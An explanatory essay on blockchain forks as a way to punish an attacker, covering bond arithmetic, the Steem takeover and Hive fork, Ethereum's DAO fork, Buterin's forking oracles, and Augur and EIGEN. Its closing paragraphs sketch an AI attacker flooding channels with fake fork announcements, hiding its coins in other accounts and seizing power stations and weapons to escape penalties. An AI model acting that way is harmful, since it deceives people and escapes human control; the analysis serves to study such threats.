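Custodians abroad, delays and automatic penalties all have to work during an attack or soon after it. If they all fail on a blockchain, the victims' one remaining option is to copy the public ledger, delete the attacker's coins from the copy and do business there. Programmers call it a fork when part of a community continues a ledger or token under changed rules or balances.

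The attacker keeps every coin on the old ledger, but those coins are worth only what other people will give for them. For a fork to work as a penalty, outsiders must be able to see who was at fault, or they won't agree on whose coins to delete. They also need to organize through channels the attacker doesn't control, and traders and exchanges must accept the coins on the copy.

### What a fork takes from a winner

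Suppose an agent is certain to win and has no future fees to lose, so no ordinary bond can deter it. Its bond, B, consists of coins on the ledger it will capture. If people leave that ledger, the coins lose a fraction m of their value, so after winning the agent gets back a bond worth only (1 − m)B.

If the prize, W, also consists of those coins, it shrinks by the same fraction. Attacking then yields (1 − m)(W + B), so honesty is at least as good when B ≥ (1 − m)W/m. If the prize is something else, such as dollars in a bank, attacking yields W + (1 − m)B, and the bond must be at least W/m. For a prize of $100 million:

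| Value that leaves the old ledger | Bond needed if the prize is in the same coins | Bond needed if the prize is outside the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| None | no bond is enough | no bond is enough |
| 10% | $900 million | $1 billion |
| 50% | $100 million | $200 million |
| 90% | $11 million | $111 million |

A fork can therefore deter even an agent that is sure to win, as long as the agent expects most people to leave.

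### The takeover of Steem

Steem is a blockchain for blogging, where readers' votes earn coins for authors. Coin holders elect 20 block producers, who run the ledger and can change its rules if 17 of them agree. Each holder can vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote carries the holder's full stake, so the united group with the most stake can fill all 20 seats.

In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain TRON, bought Steemit Inc., the company that had launched Steem. Steemit owned coins it had created before the public joined. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts them at about 20 percent of the supply, while a survey of attacks on token-governed projects, also titled *SoK*, puts Sun's share at 30 percent. Steemit had promised never to vote with these coins, but Sun had not. On February 24, the block producers changed the software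 so that the coins could not be moved or used to vote.

On March 2, newcomers replaced all 20 leading producers within an hour and lifted the freeze. Li and colleagues traced the takeover to eight accounts that voted identically through the same proxy. Three of them belonged to the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which held coins for their customers. According to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, the exchanges together staked more than 42 million coins. The number of voters needed to account for more than half of block production fell from 49 before the takeover to two afterward.

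DSHR's Blog (2020) quotes Buterin calling this a "de facto bribe attack", in which exchanges got customers' votes in return for convenience. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reports that Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes. The new producers were already in place by then.

People disagreed about who had defected. According to ForkLog, Sun called the old producers "hackers", and a community member replied that voters had elected them and they had hacked nothing. The producers had frozen coins that Sun had paid for, and he had regained control of those coins by using others that belonged to the exchanges' customers. Many users blamed Sun, but an outsider could reasonably have blamed both sides.

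### Moving to Hive

The old producers and their supporters launched a copy of Steem, called Hive, on March 20. Hive's announcement promised almost every user the same balance as on Steem, so someone with 10 STEEM would also receive 10 HIVE. Users could log in with their existing keys and find their old posts. Moving was easy because they didn't have to give up their STEEM or find a buyer for it.

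Hive issued no coins to match those that Steemit had created for itself. It also excluded accounts that had "actively contributed to (and publicly declared support for)" the centralization of Steem. Readers of the announcement repeatedly asked for a list of these accounts, and some complained that Hive was punishing dissent. A fork has no judge, so the people who write the new ledger decide who was an attacker and who merely took the attackers' side.

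Leaving for a copy doesn't protect what people still own on the original, so Steem's new producers could punish people too. In May 2020, they confiscated about $6.3 million in coins, but someone took the coins back at once, according to cryptonewz (2020). A letter from the affected users' lawyer called the confiscation a "planned theft", while Steemit accused the producers who had helped to create Hive of betraying Steem's holders.

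Most of the old leadership moved to Hive. Of the 27 leading producers on Hive, only two stopped work after the takeover, while on Steem the old leaders had all lost their positions within two months. Li and colleagues found that after the split, voting power was more widely spread on Hive than on Steem, but less widely than it had been on Steem before the takeover. On the day of the fork, the smallest group of voters that accounted for more than half of the blocks had 29 members on Hive and five on Steem.

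In August 2026, one HIVE cost $0.042 and the circulating supply was worth $23 million, according to The Block's *Hive (HIVE) USD Price*. The Block's *Steem (STEEM) USD Price* gave $0.037 and $20.4 million for STEEM. Someone who held 100 coins before the split and kept both sets would have had $7.90, while a holder excluded from the new chain would have had only the STEEM, worth $3.70. By this measure, the fork took about 53 percent of the value of the attacker's stake.

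That percentage has changed a lot, and it doesn't measure what STEEM would have been worth without the takeover. HIVE reached $3.42 in November 2021, according to CoinMarketCap's *Hive price*, and has since lost almost 99 percent of that value. STEEM recovered slightly to $0.043 in November 2026, according to CoinMarketCap's *Steem price*. Sun lost his share of the copy but kept a working blockchain, and his coins there still have some value.

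A freeze can also succeed before an attacker wins. In December 2021, Block.one, the company that had launched the EOSIO blockchain, planned to transfer its early coins to another company. EOSIO's producers stopped Block.one from controlling those coins. In *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*, Li, Palanisamy and colleagues attribute the different outcome to EOSIO's stronger resistance to takeovers. Block.one's coins were also only about 6 percent of the supply.

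### Ethereum's fork after the DAO theft

Ethereum's best-known fork also stripped a thief of stolen money, but the thief had not taken over the ledger. In spring 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether into The DAO, a fund whose members would choose its investments by vote. In June, someone exploited an error in its program and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into a similar fund. The program's rules locked the money there for several weeks.

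Ethereum's developers used that time to write software that moved the ether to a contract where the investors could withdraw it. Most miners and users adopted the software on July 20. The thief had broken no rule of Ethereum itself, and some users objected that a ledger was worthless if a majority could rewrite it whenever a program did something unpopular. They continued the original ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still owned the coins.

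By that autumn, a classic coin was worth roughly a tenth as much as an ordinary ether. The fork had therefore taken about nine-tenths of what the thief would otherwise have had, a far heavier penalty than Sun's at 2026 prices. Ethereum was also an easier case, because its miners were willing to change it. *Patterns for Blockchain Data Migration* (2019) notes that a fork of this kind needs the agreement of whoever governs the ledger. On Steem, the attacker had replaced the people in charge, so they had to govern a copy instead.

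### Buterin's trade-off

Before either fork, Buterin had argued that designers must choose between two weaknesses. In what he calls an objective system, a computer can work out the correct result from the published data and the rules alone, but it will follow a bribed majority as readily as an honest one. In a subjective system, people also use what they know from elsewhere, such as the news or a participant's reputation. They can then reject a bribed result, but somebody has to keep watch, and people may disagree.

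His purest subjective system splits whenever participants disagree, and people choose which copy to use. Nobody could make that choice for thousands of small decisions, so he proposes ordinary voting with a fork as a last resort. For example, an oracle might pay voters $10 for agreeing with the majority. For an hour after the vote, anyone can put down $500 and declare the answer wrong. If someone does, the oracle splits into two copies, one for each answer.

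The challenger loses the $500 deposit on the copy that keeps the original answer. On the other copy, the challenger gets back twice the deposit, taken from voters who gave the wrong answer. The stakes for other voters also rise on both copies, where they earn $50 if their answer matches the copy's and lose $100 if it doesn't.

Suppose people soon abandon the copy with the false answer. If most voters lie, a voter who joins them earns $10 at best, while a lone challenger who tells the truth gains $550. If most voters are honest, someone who lies and challenges them loses $600. Telling the truth is then the best choice in both cases, and an attacker can no longer corrupt the vote for free with a P + epsilon bribe. This depends on people recognizing the truth and using the right copy.

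Software can't use news reports to tell which copy is genuine, so Buterin suggests that it follow the copy whose token has the higher price. An attacker could mislead the software by buying the false copy's tokens to raise their price, but would have to outspend everyone selling them and would end up with tokens that few people wanted.

### Tokens built to split

Augur, a betting market on Ethereum that opened in 2018, turned this idea into a working design. Holders of its token report the results of events, and people who dispute a report must post larger and larger bonds. If a bond reaches 2.5 percent of all tokens, Augur splits into one copy for each possible result. Holders have 60 days to move their tokens to a copy, and can't undo the move. Nobody should want to bet on a copy with a false result, so the tokens moved there should become worthless.

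The money people have bet is in other currencies, so it can't be split in the same way, and all of it goes to the copy that attracts the most tokens. If every holder moves their tokens to a copy, an attacker needs more than half of the tokens to capture $100 million in bets, so the attack can't be profitable once all the tokens together are worth over $200 million. But if honest holders move only 20 percent of the tokens, the attacker needs just over 20 percent, and the tokens must be worth $500 million to give the same protection.

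EIGEN, a token from 2024, extends the approach to many kinds of work. Its designer, Eigen Labs, runs EigenLayer, where operators stake tokens to guarantee that they will do digital jobs properly. EIGEN is for offenses that software can't prove but that any two reasonable observers would agree on, such as an oracle reporting that a bitcoin costs one dollar. It can't help when outsiders can't tell who is lying. If operators leak a secret, for instance, the owner may know that they did it, but outsiders can't rule out that the owner leaked it.

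Anyone can challenge a dishonest majority by creating a new version of the token that leaves out the offenders' stakes. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens worth $1 each, and dishonest operators have staked 300. The challenger issues a version that only the owners of the other 700 can claim. If everyone adopts it and the total value stays at $1,000, each new token is worth about $1.43, and the offenders' 300 old tokens are worthless.

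The challenger must first burn some old tokens. It recovers their value, plus a reward, only if the community adopts the new version. If it burns $1 million of tokens and the reward is $250,000, a challenge is profitable on average only when the chance of adoption is above 80 percent. The burn requirement discourages frivolous challenges, but a victim without $1 million has to find partners. A challenge must also strip a minimum share of all tokens, because a small offense doesn't justify switching everyone to a new token.

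Other applications, such as lending markets, may hold EIGEN without detecting that it has forked. EigenLayer's *EIGEN Token Overview* describes a design with separate tokens for staking and trading. The staking token can fork, and holders of the trading token can later exchange it for the right version. In the first version of this design, a security council can make emergency changes to the staking contract. Eigen Labs assumes that the council is honest, since a corrupt one could release the stakes without the usual delay. An attacker that captured the council could then withdraw and sell before anyone had organized a fork. Later versions are meant to remove this weakness by putting the delay in a contract that nobody governs.

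No dispute in Augur's first years grew large enough to split its token, and there is no sign that anyone has forked EIGEN to punish dishonest operators. EigenLayer introduced ordinary slashing in April 2025, so by 2026 its services could take stakes through their own software without a fork. The threat of a fork may have deterred attackers, but there may also have been too little money at stake to attract them.

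### Where copying fails

Buterin's design requires that a system that may split control nothing of value in the layer beneath it. Copying an oracle's tokens is harmless, but if the oracle also holds a million ether, the copies will have competing claims to the same million. The fund manager's investors would have this problem if the agent captured the ledger that recorded its bond and moved $100 million out of a bank. A fork could delete the bond but couldn't bring back the money.

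The same is true of digital tokens that a company promises to exchange for dollars. After a fork there are twice as many tokens but no more dollars, so the company has to choose which copy to honor. If it honors the attacker's copy, people who leave for the other one lose their savings, so many will stay. An attacker might therefore need to persuade or threaten only that company.

A fork also has to happen before the attacker sells, because deleting coins that have already been sold punishes whoever bought them. Steem releases staked coins in 13 weekly installments, so in the 18 days between the takeover and Hive's launch, an attacker could have withdrawn at most two of them, about 15 percent of its stake. A fork can punish an exchange's customers for what the exchange does. Hive warned that if an exchange supported an emergency change to Steem before the launch, its customers would receive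 no HIVE for the coins they kept there.

People also need to know which coins are the attacker's. On Steem this was easy, because the takeover used well-known accounts. An attacker that had spread its coins over thousands of anonymous accounts would receive most of them again on the copy, and could then attack the copy too. Hive's 30-day wait before newly staked coins can vote would give people time to react, but they would still have to work out which accounts to exclude.

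Steem's users could talk freely enough to organize. They announced Hive on Steem, although the new producers might have tried to suppress the post. Below the announcement, one reader asked whether an account that claimed to speak for an exchange was genuine. A capable AI could exploit such doubts by publishing dozens of convincing announcements, each for a different copy of the ledger, including some copies that preserved the AI's coins under other names. Many people would probably stay on the old ledger because they wouldn't know which copy everyone else was choosing.

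Hive also relied on more than 30 developers and on exchanges willing to list its coin. An attacker able to arrest, threaten or kill those people could stop a fork even if everyone knew who was at fault. And a fork hurts only an attacker that needs other people to accept its coins. An AI that controlled power stations, factories and weapons could take what it wanted without paying, so deleting all its coins would not weaken it.
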